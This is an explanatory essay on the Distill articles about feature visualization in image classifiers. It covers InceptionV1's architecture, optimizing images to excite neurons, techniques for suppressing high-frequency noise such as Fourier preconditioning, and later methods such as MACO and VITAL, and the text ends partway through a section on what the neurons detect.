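# The Distill essays on what neural networks see, from Feature Visualization (2017) to Multimodal Neurons (2021)

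## The networks the essays studied and the journal that published them

Between November 2017 and March 2021, a small group of researchers, first at Google and later at OpenAI, published illustrated essays about what happens inside neural networks that recognize images. Such a network is a long series of arithmetic steps that depend on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network labels most of a large collection of photographs correctly. The people who built it then have a working classifier but very little idea what the intermediate steps compute. The researchers tried to find out by making images that strongly activated a given part of the network.

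The essays appeared in *Distill*, an online journal of machine learning research. The six main ones are these:

- In *Feature Visualization* (7 November 2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert showed how to make such images by optimization.
- In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (6 March 2018), Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues combined the images with estimates of how much each piece of a network contributed to its answer.
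- In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (25 July 2018), Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti and colleagues extended the image-making technique to unusual ways of describing an image, for instance as the texture on a 3D model.
- In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (6 March 2019), Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues arranged a million samples of a network's internal activity on one map.
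- In *Zoom In* (10 March 2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues moved from pictures of the pieces to the weights that connect them.
- In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (4 March 2021), Gabriel Goh, Olah and colleagues examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

### From pixels to classes

Most of the essays take their examples from a single network. A team mostly at Google built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, where it won the classification task of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) named the general design Inception and the competition entry GoogLeNet, after LeNet, an older network by Yann LeCun. Olah's group called this same network "GoogLeNet" in the first essays and "InceptionV1" in the later ones.

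About a hundred of the 1,000 classes are kinds of dog. Very few describe people, even though people appear in many of the photographs. A network that has to tell a hundred kinds of dog apart will have many parts that respond to dogs, which helps explain why dogs keep appearing in the essays.

InceptionV1 takes a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each. Its first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 × 7 × 3, that slides across the image. At each position, it multiplies its weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Negative totals become zero. The sliding operation is called a convolution, and a network built from such steps is a convolutional network. The first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, so each produces a 112 × 112 grid of results, and the 64 grids form a stack.

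The next convolution treats that stack as if it were an image with 64 colours. Leaving the step size aside, every convolutional layer follows the same rule:

output[x, y, z] = max(0, b[z] + Σ w[i, j, c, z] · input[x+i, y+j, c])

Here x and y give the position, z numbers the filter, and the sum runs over the offsets i and j within the filter's window and over all the input's channels c. b[z] is a constant that training also sets. The weights w do not depend on x or y, so the network applies the same filter at every position. A filter that responds to a curve in the top left corner will respond to the same curve at the bottom right.

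Now and then a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small window, which halves the height and width of the grid. After the opening convolutions and two pooling steps the grid has shrunk to 28 × 28. From there the network consists of nine larger blocks, and these are the layers whose names run through the essays. In the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues published, they have these sizes:

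- mixed3a and mixed3b have a 28 × 28 grid, with 256 and 480 channels.
- mixed4a, mixed4b and mixed4c have a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels each. On the same grid, mixed4d has 528 and mixed4e has 832.
- mixed5a and mixed5b have a 7 × 7 grid, with 832 and 1,024 channels.

The deeper the layer, the coarser the grid and the more detectors the network runs at each point of it.

Each block applies filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the results. In mixed4c, 128 channels come from 1 × 1 filters, 256 from 3 × 3 filters, 64 from 5 × 5 filters and 64 from a branch that pools first, for a total of 512. A 5 × 5 filter applied to all 512 channels of mixed4b would need 12,800 weights. Szegedy and colleagues therefore put a 1 × 1 convolution in front that reduces the 512 channels to 24, so that the 5 × 5 filter needs only 600. Because of such reductions, the whole network has one-twelfth as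 many parameters as the one that had won the competition two years earlier.

After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 7 × 7 grid and multiplies the resulting list by one last table of weights. Out come 1,000 scores, one per class, called logits. A final formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability[k] = exp(logit[k]) / Σ exp(logit[j])

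A logit is best thought of as the evidence for one class taken alone, while a probability also depends on the logits of the other 999 classes. Only averaging and weighted sums lie between mixed5b and the logits, so anyone can calculate exactly how much a mixed5b channel added to the logit for "fireboat". The path from earlier layers is nonlinear at every block, so their contributions can only be estimated.

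Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post that accompanied the first essay, said that successive layers detect edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Two years later Carter, Armstrong and colleagues described mixed3b as a layer of textures and simple patterns. They found things like eyes, leaves and water in mixed4c, and abstractions close to the classes themselves in mixed5b. This ordering comes from looking at visualizations, so its reliability depends on theirs.

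### The cube of activations

Feed one photograph to InceptionV1, stop at mixed4c, and the result is a block of numbers 14 high, 14 wide and 512 deep. The numbers are activations, and there are 100,352 of them. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* Olah and colleagues drew this block as a cube and pointed out that there are several ways to slice it, which correspond to the basic terms of the field:

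- A neuron, strictly speaking, is one cell of the cube: one detector at one position.
- A channel is a whole 14 × 14 sheet: one detector at all positions.
- An activation vector is a column through the cube: the values that all 512 channels take at one position. It records the layer's response to one patch of the photograph.

The researchers often use "neuron" more loosely to mean the whole channel, which is harmless where position does not matter. Distill's *Thread: Circuits* (2020), which introduces a series of short articles that began with *Zoom In*, describes InceptionV1 as having "around 10,000 unique neurons". That figure makes sense only if each detector is counted once, regardless of how many positions it runs at, because mixed4c alone has ten times as many cells. A label such as "mixed4a, unit 11" likewise means channel 11 of that layer.

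An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per channel. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as half of channel 10 plus half of channel 200. To measure how strongly a direction is present at some position, one takes the dot product of the activation vector and the direction, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A single neuron is a direction with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0.

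A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. In the glossary to *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues defined it as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number computed from the image, and identified a network's features with directions, often with individual neurons. It still helps to distinguish features from neurons. A neuron is a component anyone can find in the code, but whether one neuron stands for one feature is an empirical question that comes up in nearly every essay.

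The oldest way to investigate what a neuron responds to is to collect dataset examples. A researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records how strongly the neuron responds to each, and looks at the highest-ranked ones. If the top twenty all show dog snouts, the neuron probably responds to dog snouts, or to fur, or to the lawns on which people photograph their dogs. Photographs contain many things at once, which is the main reason for wanting images generated specifically for the neuron.

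### Two kinds of question

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert began the first essay, *Feature Visualization*, by dividing research on interpreting networks into two threads. Feature visualization uses example images to show what a part of the network responds to in general. Attribution estimates which parts of a particular input, or which parts of the network, were responsible for the output. For a photograph that InceptionV1 labels "Labrador retriever", feature visualization can suggest that a certain channel detects floppy ears, and attribution can estimate how much that channel raised the Labrador logit. A researcher needs both methods to know what the channel detects and whether it mattered for the label. The terms were not yet standard in 2017, and the three complained in a note that some papers called attribution "feature visualization".

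The mathematical core of feature visualization fits on one line. As the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) puts it, one looks for the image

x* = arg max a(θ, x)

where a is the activation of the chosen neuron, θ stands for the network's weights and x for the image. Training keeps the photographs fixed and changes the weights. This procedure, called activation maximization, keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

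Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka at Google used a related method to make the psychedelic pictures known as DeepDream, which amplify whatever a whole layer responds to. The pictures set off a small art movement. Researchers disagreed about whether single neurons mean anything. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions in a layer look just as meaningful as individual neurons, but in 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions.

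Szegedy was also the first author of the InceptionV1 paper, and Erhan co-authored both that paper and the sceptical one. So some of the people who had raised the doubt also helped create the network that Olah's group used to argue for meaningful neurons. The question was still open in 2020, when Olah and colleagues wrote that many researchers thought it almost trivially true that meaningful neurons exist, while many others thought the reported cases were mistakes.

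Given that dispute, the choice of network deserves some suspicion. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues said they used InceptionV1 "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful", and that they were still investigating why. That is a sensible way to pick a network for trying out new tools, but a high share of legible neurons in InceptionV1 is weak evidence about networks in general, because they chose the network for its legibility. Its size was also an attraction, since the editors of the Circuits thread considered 10,000 neurons a large number but few enough for a group to study one by one.

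### *Distill* and its authors

A few *Distill* articles were online in 2016, but the journal formally launched on 20 March 2017. Announcing it, Nielsen (2017) complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s and that PDFs were not an exciting form. *Distill* articles were web pages that would ideally combine explanation, code, data and interactive diagrams, so that readers could change a model and immediately see the effect. The journal was otherwise conventional, with reviewers, a steering committee and the identifiers that let academics get credit for their articles. The interactive format suited this line of work unusually well. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, for example, shows every channel of InceptionV1, so readers who suspect that the article includes only the most attractive neurons can look at the rest.

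Distill's founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. According to the journal's list of articles, Olah and Schubert co-wrote all six essays, Carter four and Mordvintsev the first three. To keep the roles of author and editor separate, outsiders served as acting editors. Ian Goodfellow handled the review of the first essay, Justin Gilmer that of the second and Phillip Isola that of the activation atlas. Three reviewers read each of these essays, most of them anonymously. Bau, whose own work had argued for interpretable neurons, signed his review.

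Distill (2018), an update from the editors, acknowledged that social ties within a small community created many potential conflicts of interest. Three years later, the editors mentioned critics who saw the journal as a way to promote the people who ran it. These concerns are a reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders than to the fact that an essay passed review, though they do not dispute any particular finding. *Zoom In* calls for extra care because it belongs to the Circuits thread. The thread's editors described its contents as early-stage exploratory research and mostly let its existing authors decide what else to include.

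Over the same years the group changed employers. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) introduced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* on Google's research blog and signed as members of the Google Brain team. A year later Carter (2019), writing from Google, described joint work with colleagues at OpenAI in a post on the same blog, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. In March 2020, *Zoom In* listed OpenAI as the affiliation of all six of its authors, including Carter, Olah and Schubert. Mordvintsev was not one of the six, but *Zoom In* credited his early explorations with opening the paths they still followed.

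*Distill* went on hiatus on 2 July 2021, four months after the essay on CLIP. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a one-year break that might become indefinite, and gave burnout among the journal's volunteers as one reason. The editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, and they had found it hard to mentor authors whom they might then have to reject. They also no longer believed the journal's founding idea, that its status would make universities take interactive articles seriously. They now thought that liberal institutions would value good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones had not changed their position. The hiatus became indefinite, and *Distill* no longer accepts submissions.

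## Feature Visualization (2017): how to make an image that excites a neuron

The method starts with an image of faint random noise. A program runs the image through InceptionV1 and measures how strongly the chosen neuron responds. It then works out, for every pixel and colour, how much a slightly higher value would raise or lower that response. It changes all the values a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. One sequence of pictures in *Feature Visualization* shows the noise turning into the pattern that excites unit 11 of mixed4a.

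The "how much" numbers form the gradient of the response with respect to the image. Training software already calculates gradients with respect to the weights, by working backwards through the network from the last layer to the first, and the same backward pass yields gradients for the pixels. If x is the image, f(x) the quantity to increase and η the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps, then each step is

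x ← x + η · ∇f(x)

The hard parts are choosing f and keeping the result from turning into noise. Most of the essay's technical work is on preventing noise.

### What to maximize

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared five choices of f, which optimization researchers call the objective:

| Objective | Formula | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | what one detector responds to at one position |
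| Channel | sum of layer[x, y, z] over all x and y | what the detector responds to anywhere |
| Layer | sum of layer[x, y, z]² over all x, y and z | whatever the whole layer responds to |
| Logit | logit[k] | evidence for class k |
| Probability | softmax[k] | class k as against all other classes |

Large areas of the image may hardly affect the neuron objective. The channel objective fills the whole picture with copies of the pattern, because every area lies near the centre of some neuron's field of view. Most of the essay's images use the channel objective. DeepDream uses the layer objective, which amplifies existing responses because it squares each neuron's activation, so a neuron that already responds twice as strongly counts twice as much in the gradient.

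For a class such as "fireboat", probability sounds like the natural thing to maximize, but the three researchers got better-looking images from logits. The softmax formula suggests why. If p[k] is the probability of class k, then

∂p[k]/∂logit[k] = p[k] · (1 − p[k])

∂p[k]/∂logit[j] = −p[k] · p[j] for every other class j

The probabilities add up to one, so the 999 negative terms together are exactly as large as the positive one. Half of the total pressure therefore goes into lowering the evidence for the other classes, and lowering it doesn't require the image to look like a fireboat.

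Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also considered the explanation that the softmax is simply hard to optimize through. When every class starts with a probability near one in a thousand, the derivatives are tiny. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the small factor p[k] from them, and a similar trick had helped in work on adversarial examples. They tried it and saw no improvement over raw probabilities. This is some evidence that the other classes cause the problem, since taking the logarithm doesn't change the balance between the class and its alternatives, but they did not claim to have settled the question.

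### Why the plain version produces noise

Lucid, the open-source library that implements the essay's techniques, includes a notebook that repeats the naive attempt. It optimizes the pixels of a 64 × 64 image for channel 452 of mixed4b and prints snapshots after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. Such a run produces a picture full of fine, meaningless texture to which the network responds very strongly. After many steps, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear as well, but the texture dominates, and careful tuning of the learning rate does not remove it. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, images that fool a network through small changes that mean nothing to a person.

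Part of the trouble comes from the way gradients travel backwards through a convolution. A pixel's gradient is the sum of contributions from every filter window that covers it. When the filter moves by more than one pixel at a time (a stride above one), the windows may not cover all pixels equally often. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, every second pixel along a row lies in two windows and the pixels in between lie in one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels get contributions from four windows and others from one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboard patterns in gradients to this uneven coverage. The coverage is also uneven in the first layer of InceptionV1, where a filter seven pixels wide moves in steps of two, so a pixel away from the border lies in 9, 12 or 16 windows, depending on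 its position in the grid.

The gradient can form a regular pattern unrelated to the image even when the filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example with a 2 × 2 filter and a stride of two, so each pixel lies in exactly one window. Three of the weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. On a blank image, the gradient is then −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the rest.

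Max pooling adds a more irregular texture. In the backward pass, the largest value in each window gets the whole gradient and its neighbours get zero. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues tested this in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023) on ResNet50, a later and deeper classifier. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, and followed a similar pattern in an untrained copy of the network. Average pooling gave clearly smoother gradients. They also found that a gradient stripped of its high frequencies predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the full gradient. Much of the fine structure is therefore a by-product of the architecture and carries little information.

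An uneven gradient explains how the texture gets into the image, but not why trained networks respond to it so strongly. Fel, Boissin and colleagues noted in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that the patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The patterns therefore also depend on what the network has learned. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they did not fully understand the noise, and that still seems the right position.

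### Three ways to suppress it

Researchers had been trying to reduce the noise for years, and "Feature Visualization" sorts their methods by how strongly they restrict the image. Three families of methods fall between no restriction, which produces adversarial texture, and the strongest possible restriction, which returns dataset examples with their accidental contents.

Frequency penalties directly reduce the fine texture. Any image is a sum of waves, called its Fourier components, which range from broad, low-frequency ones that span the picture to fine, high-frequency ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Total variation, which Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in this setting in 2015, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Anh Nguyen and colleagues instead blurred the image after every step, which shrinks the fine waves more than the broad ones and so has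 the same effect as a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods also weaken real edges, because edges consist of high frequencies just as noise does. Mike Tyka's bilateral filter reduces this problem a little by blurring within areas and mostly sparing their borders.

The second family of methods favors images that still excite the neuron after being moved slightly. Instead of f(x), these methods maximize the average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ, such as shifts by a few pixels, small rotations and changes of scale. In practice, the program draws one new transformation at each step. Even small transformations help a great deal. Shifts work well against checkerboards, as Odena and colleagues explained, because the uneven pattern falls on different pixels each time and partly cancels out.

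However, transformations remove detail that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, even if the neuron depends on it, and the finished image is no longer the strongest stimulus. Fel and colleagues measured this effect on FlexiViT, a modern image classifier. Images made by the essay's method reached an average logit of 3.22 with transformations and 12.4 without them. The images made without transformations were further from real photographs by both of the measures they used.

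Learned priors go furthest. Here a second network, trained on real photographs, supplies the notion of what an image looks like. It may be a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, in which case one optimizes the list. Or it may estimate how probable an image is, and one adds the logarithm of that estimate to the objective. The addition has a neat consequence for class probabilities, because by Bayes' rule

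log p(class | image) + log p(image) = log p(image | class) + constant

The sum is largest for the most typical image of the class, so probability becomes a sensible objective. The results are the most photorealistic of any method, but their realism makes them harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to fur and the generator has only ever produced whole animals, the picture will show a whole animal, and a viewer can't tell whether the legs came from the generator or from the network being studied.

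Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used random transformations and no learned prior to make their own images. They used a change of coordinates instead of a frequency penalty.

### Changing the coordinates

Some earlier methods removed high frequencies from the gradient rather than from the image. Mordvintsev found that evening out the gradient's frequencies had a dramatic effect, and Olah reinterpreted this as ordinary gradient ascent in a different coordinate system. In their note on who did what, they call the essay's section on this probably its biggest technical contribution.

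Suppose that a list of numbers z describes the image, and that a fixed matrix A turns z into pixels:

x = Az

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇f(x), where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. One step of gradient ascent on z is therefore

z ← z + η · Aᵀ∇f(x)

Multiplying both sides by A shows what happens to the image:

x ← x + η · AAᵀ∇f(x)

The image now follows its gradient multiplied by AAᵀ, which is called preconditioning in optimization. If A is invertible, every image remains possible and the maxima of f stay where they were, so preconditioning changes only how fast the image moves in each direction.

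As a first guess at a good A, Feature Visualization proposes coordinates in which natural images are decorrelated and whitened, so the numbers in z vary independently and by equal amounts. AAᵀ is then the covariance matrix of the pixels, which records how much each pair of pixels varies together. The optimization then makes rapid progress on changes that are common in photographs and slow progress on unusual ones.

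Two neighbouring pixels are enough to see the effect. Let each have variance 1 and let their correlation be 0.9, so that

AAᵀ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

A gradient of (1, 1) brightens both pixels, and multiplying it by the matrix gives (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1) brightens one pixel and darkens the other, and it becomes (0.1, −0.1). The difference between the pixels therefore changes 19 times more slowly than their sum. A gradient of (1, 0), which brightens only the first pixel, becomes (1, 0.9), so the second pixel gets brighter too, even though this does nothing to excite the neuron.

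A full image has far too many pixels for anyone to want to handle such a matrix directly. Fortunately, the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbour is much the same all over a photograph, and for correlations of this uniform kind the Fourier components are already uncorrelated. It only remains to scale them. Fine waves are weaker than broad ones in natural images, roughly in proportion to one over the frequency, so the parameterization becomes

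x = F⁻¹(s · z), with s = 1 / max(frequency, 1/N)

where F⁻¹ turns waves into pixels and N is the width of the image. The formula for s appears, apart from a constant factor, in ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, a public adaptation of Lucid's code. In an image 128 pixels wide, the broadest waves get a scale about 90 times larger than the finest checkerboard. As the scale enters twice, once through A and once through Aᵀ, plain gradient ascent would move the checkerboard thousands of times more slowly.

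Fourier components deal with correlations across space, but red, green and blue also rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured this correlation in the training set and removed it with a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix L such that LLᵀ equals a given covariance matrix. For the two-pixel case, L = [[1, 0], [0.9, 0.436]]. For colour, multiplying three decorrelated numbers by a 3 × 3 L gives correlated red, green and blue values, and a squashing function then keeps each between 0 and 1.

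Lucid's code departs from this description. In a Stack Overflow thread from 2020, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, Alexander Chebykin pointed out that the matrix stored in the code is not triangular and so cannot come from a Cholesky decomposition. It seems to come from a singular value decomposition, another way of taking the square root of a covariance matrix, and its columns are easy to interpret:

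- (0.26, 0.27, 0.27) changes overall brightness.
- (0.09, 0.00, −0.09) trades red against blue.
- (0.02, −0.05, 0.03) trades green against red and blue together.

By the same arithmetic, plain gradient ascent with this matrix moves brightness about 13 times faster than the red–blue balance and more than 50 times faster than the green balance. The discrepancy between essay and code is harmless for plain gradient ascent, since both matrices have the same AAᵀ up to a constant, but it does matter for the optimizer that made the essay's images.

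### What Adam does to this picture

That optimizer is Adam, one of the most common in machine learning. As Kingma and Ba explained in *Adam* (2014), it gives every coordinate its own step size:

step = α · m / √v

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of that coordinate's gradient, and v is a running average of the gradient squared. As long as the gradient keeps its sign, the fraction stays close to 1 or −1, so each coordinate moves by about α per step, whatever the size of its gradient.

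This is a problem in pixel coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (10, −0.1), so that almost everything depends on the first pixel. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, −1), which is a pure difference between the pixels, the pattern one wants to avoid. *Feature Visualization* makes the same point with the steepest direction under a limit on the largest change to any single pixel. That limit leads to steps of equal size for all pixels and to more high-frequency texture. Lucid's notebook uses Adam for its naive example, so the noise there is not due to the network's gradient alone.

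Adam does much less harm in decorrelated coordinates, but it still weakens the preconditioning because it cancels the scaling from Aᵀ and leaves only the scaling from A. In the two-pixel example, with one coordinate for the sum and one for the difference, the speeds are √1.9 and √0.1, a ratio of about 4.4 instead of 19. For the finest checkerboard in the 128-pixel image, the handicap falls from thousands to about 90.

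With Adam, the result also depends on which square root of the covariance matrix is used. For the same gradient (1, 0), Adam's first step moves the pixels in proportion to (1, 0.9) with the Cholesky matrix, and (1.20, 0.75) with separate coordinates for sum and difference. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traced effects of this kind to the squaring of each gradient entry, which gives different results after the coordinates are rotated. Plain gradient descent doesn't depend on the choice of square root. "Gradient ascent in a decorrelated space" is therefore a good explanation of why the recipe works, but it only approximately describes what the code does.

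### The published recipe

Unless a caption states otherwise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the essay's images with 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the Fourier and colour coordinates. At every step the program transformed the image as follows, with new random choices each time:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to keep the borders from causing artifacts.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
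3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Anyone could run this with Lucid, a library whose tutorial calls it a "kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". Lucid separates the objective, the parameterization and the transformations, so a user can change one and keep the others. Its notebooks stop at 512 steps by default to save time, and the developers warn in them that the colours look less saturated than in the published images. Lucid was built for TensorFlow 1, and its volunteer maintainers did not adapt it to TensorFlow 2. Lucent offers the same parameterizations for PyTorch, another framework.

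Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought that images made in decorrelated coordinates looked much better and developed faster, though they conceded that a fair comparison was hard because each method needs its own settings. They were unsure whether the new coordinates only speed up progress towards an image that plain gradient ascent would eventually reach, or act as a regularizer by leading the process to a different local maximum. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, so it had not settled on a worse image, which suggests that the coordinates only add speed. But the coordinates also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularizers switched off, which suggests that they do regularize.

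The two possibilities are less distinct than they sound, because the program stops after 2,560 steps. A component that has barely moved by then is missing from the picture, even if it would have appeared eventually. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) provides further evidence. It applies a Fourier method to a model that predicts brain activity, to find images for a brain region that responds to faces. When the optimization began at 64 × 64 pixels and moved up to 256 × 256 in stages, the target region's predicted response was 13.33 times the average of the other regions. When it began at full resolution, the ratio was 3.59. The final resolution was the same, so the order in which detail became available changed the outcome. This result comes from one model and one brain region, but it fits the view that the choice of coordinates affects the final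 image as well as the speed of optimization.

### Other ways to describe an image

Once an image is the output of some function of z, there is no need for that function to be a matrix. Any function will do as long as gradients can pass through it. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues built *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* on this observation, and they gave four reasons why the choice of function can change the result even though the objective stays the same:

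- It can make the optimization easier, as preconditioning does.
- It can enlarge or shrink basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which the process ends at a particular solution.
- It can rule out some images altogether.
- It can describe an object other than a flat image, such as a solid body with a painted surface.

Their first example concerns basins of attraction. To see how two neurons interact, one can make a row of images in which the objective shifts gradually from one neuron to the other. As each image starts from its own noise, an eye may sit in the top left corner of one and at the bottom of the next, and the differences in layout drown out the differences that matter. Their remedy was to build every image i from a part of its own and a part that all of them share:

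image[i] = σ(unique[i] + shared)

where σ squashes the values into the permitted range. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it fixes the rough layout and leaves the detail free.

They illustrated the effect with two numbers, x and y, that should each minimize (z² − 1)². This function is lowest at 1 and −1, so there are four solutions, two of which have matching signs. If x = s + u and y = s + v, where s is shared, the matrix AAᵀ from the previous derivation becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. For gradients of equal size, the sum of x and y then moves three times as far as their difference. This is the same as the case of the two correlated pixels, with images in place of pixels. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, separate gradient descent ends at x = 1 and y = −1. With the shared number, the gradient from x moves y across zero, and both end at 1.

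The most useful extension for interpreting networks was transparency. An ordinary visualization fills the whole frame, and the viewer cannot tell which parts the neuron needs. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues gave every pixel an opacity between 0 and 1 and laid the image over a background:

result = colour · opacity + background · (1 − opacity)

The background has to change at random at every step. If it were always black, a transparent pixel would look the same as a black one. With a new background each time, an area can stay transparent only if the neuron's response remains high whatever appears there.

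Without a penalty, the optimization would still make the whole image opaque, since full control over the image can only help. The objective is therefore multiplied by one minus the average opacity. When the image is nearly opaque, that factor is close to zero, and the gradient acts almost entirely to reduce opacity. As the image becomes more transparent, the neuron's response counts for more. The method suits objectives for a neuron at one position, since almost every area of the image matters to a channel objective. A transparent area may still contribute to the neuron's response, but too little to outweigh the penalty.

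The remaining examples are more artistic. A compositional pattern producing network is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Optimizing its weights produces images that can be printed at any size and look rather like light paintings. For 3D textures, the program renders an object from a random angle at each step and passes the gradient back through the rendering to the surface. This avoids the visible seams that a flat texture leaves when wrapped around a model.

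One of the artistic experiments, on style transfer, bears on the noise problem. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, and it had rarely worked well with networks outside a family called VGG. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues suspected that checkerboards in the other networks' gradients were partly to blame. They got attractive results with a model that had previously failed by switching from pixels to scaled Fourier components. Their implementation also used random transformations, unlike some earlier ones, so the switch may not account for all of the improvement.

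### Newer networks

The recipe did not work well on the classifiers that came after InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, the images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, a problem that older networks such as VGG had not shown. Adding more transformations did not help. This makes sense if the Fourier scaling only slows the growth of high frequencies, because a strong enough gradient will still produce them.

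Their method, magnitude-constrained optimization or MACO, forbids the change outright. Every Fourier component has a magnitude, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

MACO optimizes only an image's phase and keeps its magnitude fixed, because experiments found that people are more sensitive to changes in phase. This halves the number of values to optimize, and the method needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise. In tests, other classifiers recognized MACO images more often than images made with the 2017 recipe. VGG16, for instance, assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images made from one ResNet, compared with 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. People also learned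 more from the MACO images in an experiment.

Fel and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural texture, an accurate image would have to show that texture, but fixing the magnitudes to those of natural images may prevent this.

MACO looked much weaker two years later, when *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) measured how often a network assigns its own visualizations to the right class. On ResNet50, the figures were 21% for the 2017 recipe and 29% for MACO, and on DenseNet121, MACO did worse than the older method. The two papers used different networks and measures, but the gap between 90% and 29% is large enough to suggest that these methods depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

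VITAL collects reference photographs, such as members of a class or the image patches that most excite a neuron, and records the distribution of their activations in several layers. It then optimizes an image to produce a similar distribution, rather than to maximize activation. This discourages patterns that repeat all over the frame, because real photographs do not produce so many high values at once. For neurons inside the network, VITAL also weights activations by their estimated importance to the neuron, so that the grass behind an animal does not end up in a picture for an ear detector.

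ResNet50 classified 99.9% of the VITAL images correctly. As an independent check, Görgün and colleagues had CLIP name the classes, and it was right for 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. On the 2017 essay's scale, however, VITAL sits close to the dataset end. Part of the reason for making images by optimization was to learn what a neuron responds to without depending on a particular collection of photographs, but VITAL uses such a collection to define a good result. Weighting by relevance reduces that dependence but does not remove it. If a neuron also responds to something absent from the reference set, the images will make it look more selective than it is.

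Researchers still routinely use the older techniques, often on new targets. Many now visualize the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SALVE* (2025) does this with total variation and random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses Fourier components with a one-over-frequency scaling, on a network that analyses images of patients' nerve cells. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the classical regularizers to diffusion models, which generate images rather than classify them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) combines gradient ascent with the random transformations of the 2017 essay to visualize directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "cat", and reports the same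 high-frequency artifacts without the transformations.

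## Feature Visualization (2017): what it said neurons respond to

With a working method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could make a picture for every channel of InceptionV1 from mixed3a to mixed5b. In *Feature Visualization*, they used the pictures to draw conclusions about what the layers detect, what causes a neuron to fire, and whether a neuron is a sensible thing to study.

### From edges to objects

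The essay opens with pictures in five groups: edges from the first convolution, textures from mixed3a, patterns from mixed4a, parts from mixed4b and mixed4c, and objects from mixed4d and mixed4e. According to the essay, the network uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and so on. The pictures show what excites neurons at each depth, but they can't show that a texture detector gets its input from edge detectors. That requires looking at the weights, which the group did later.

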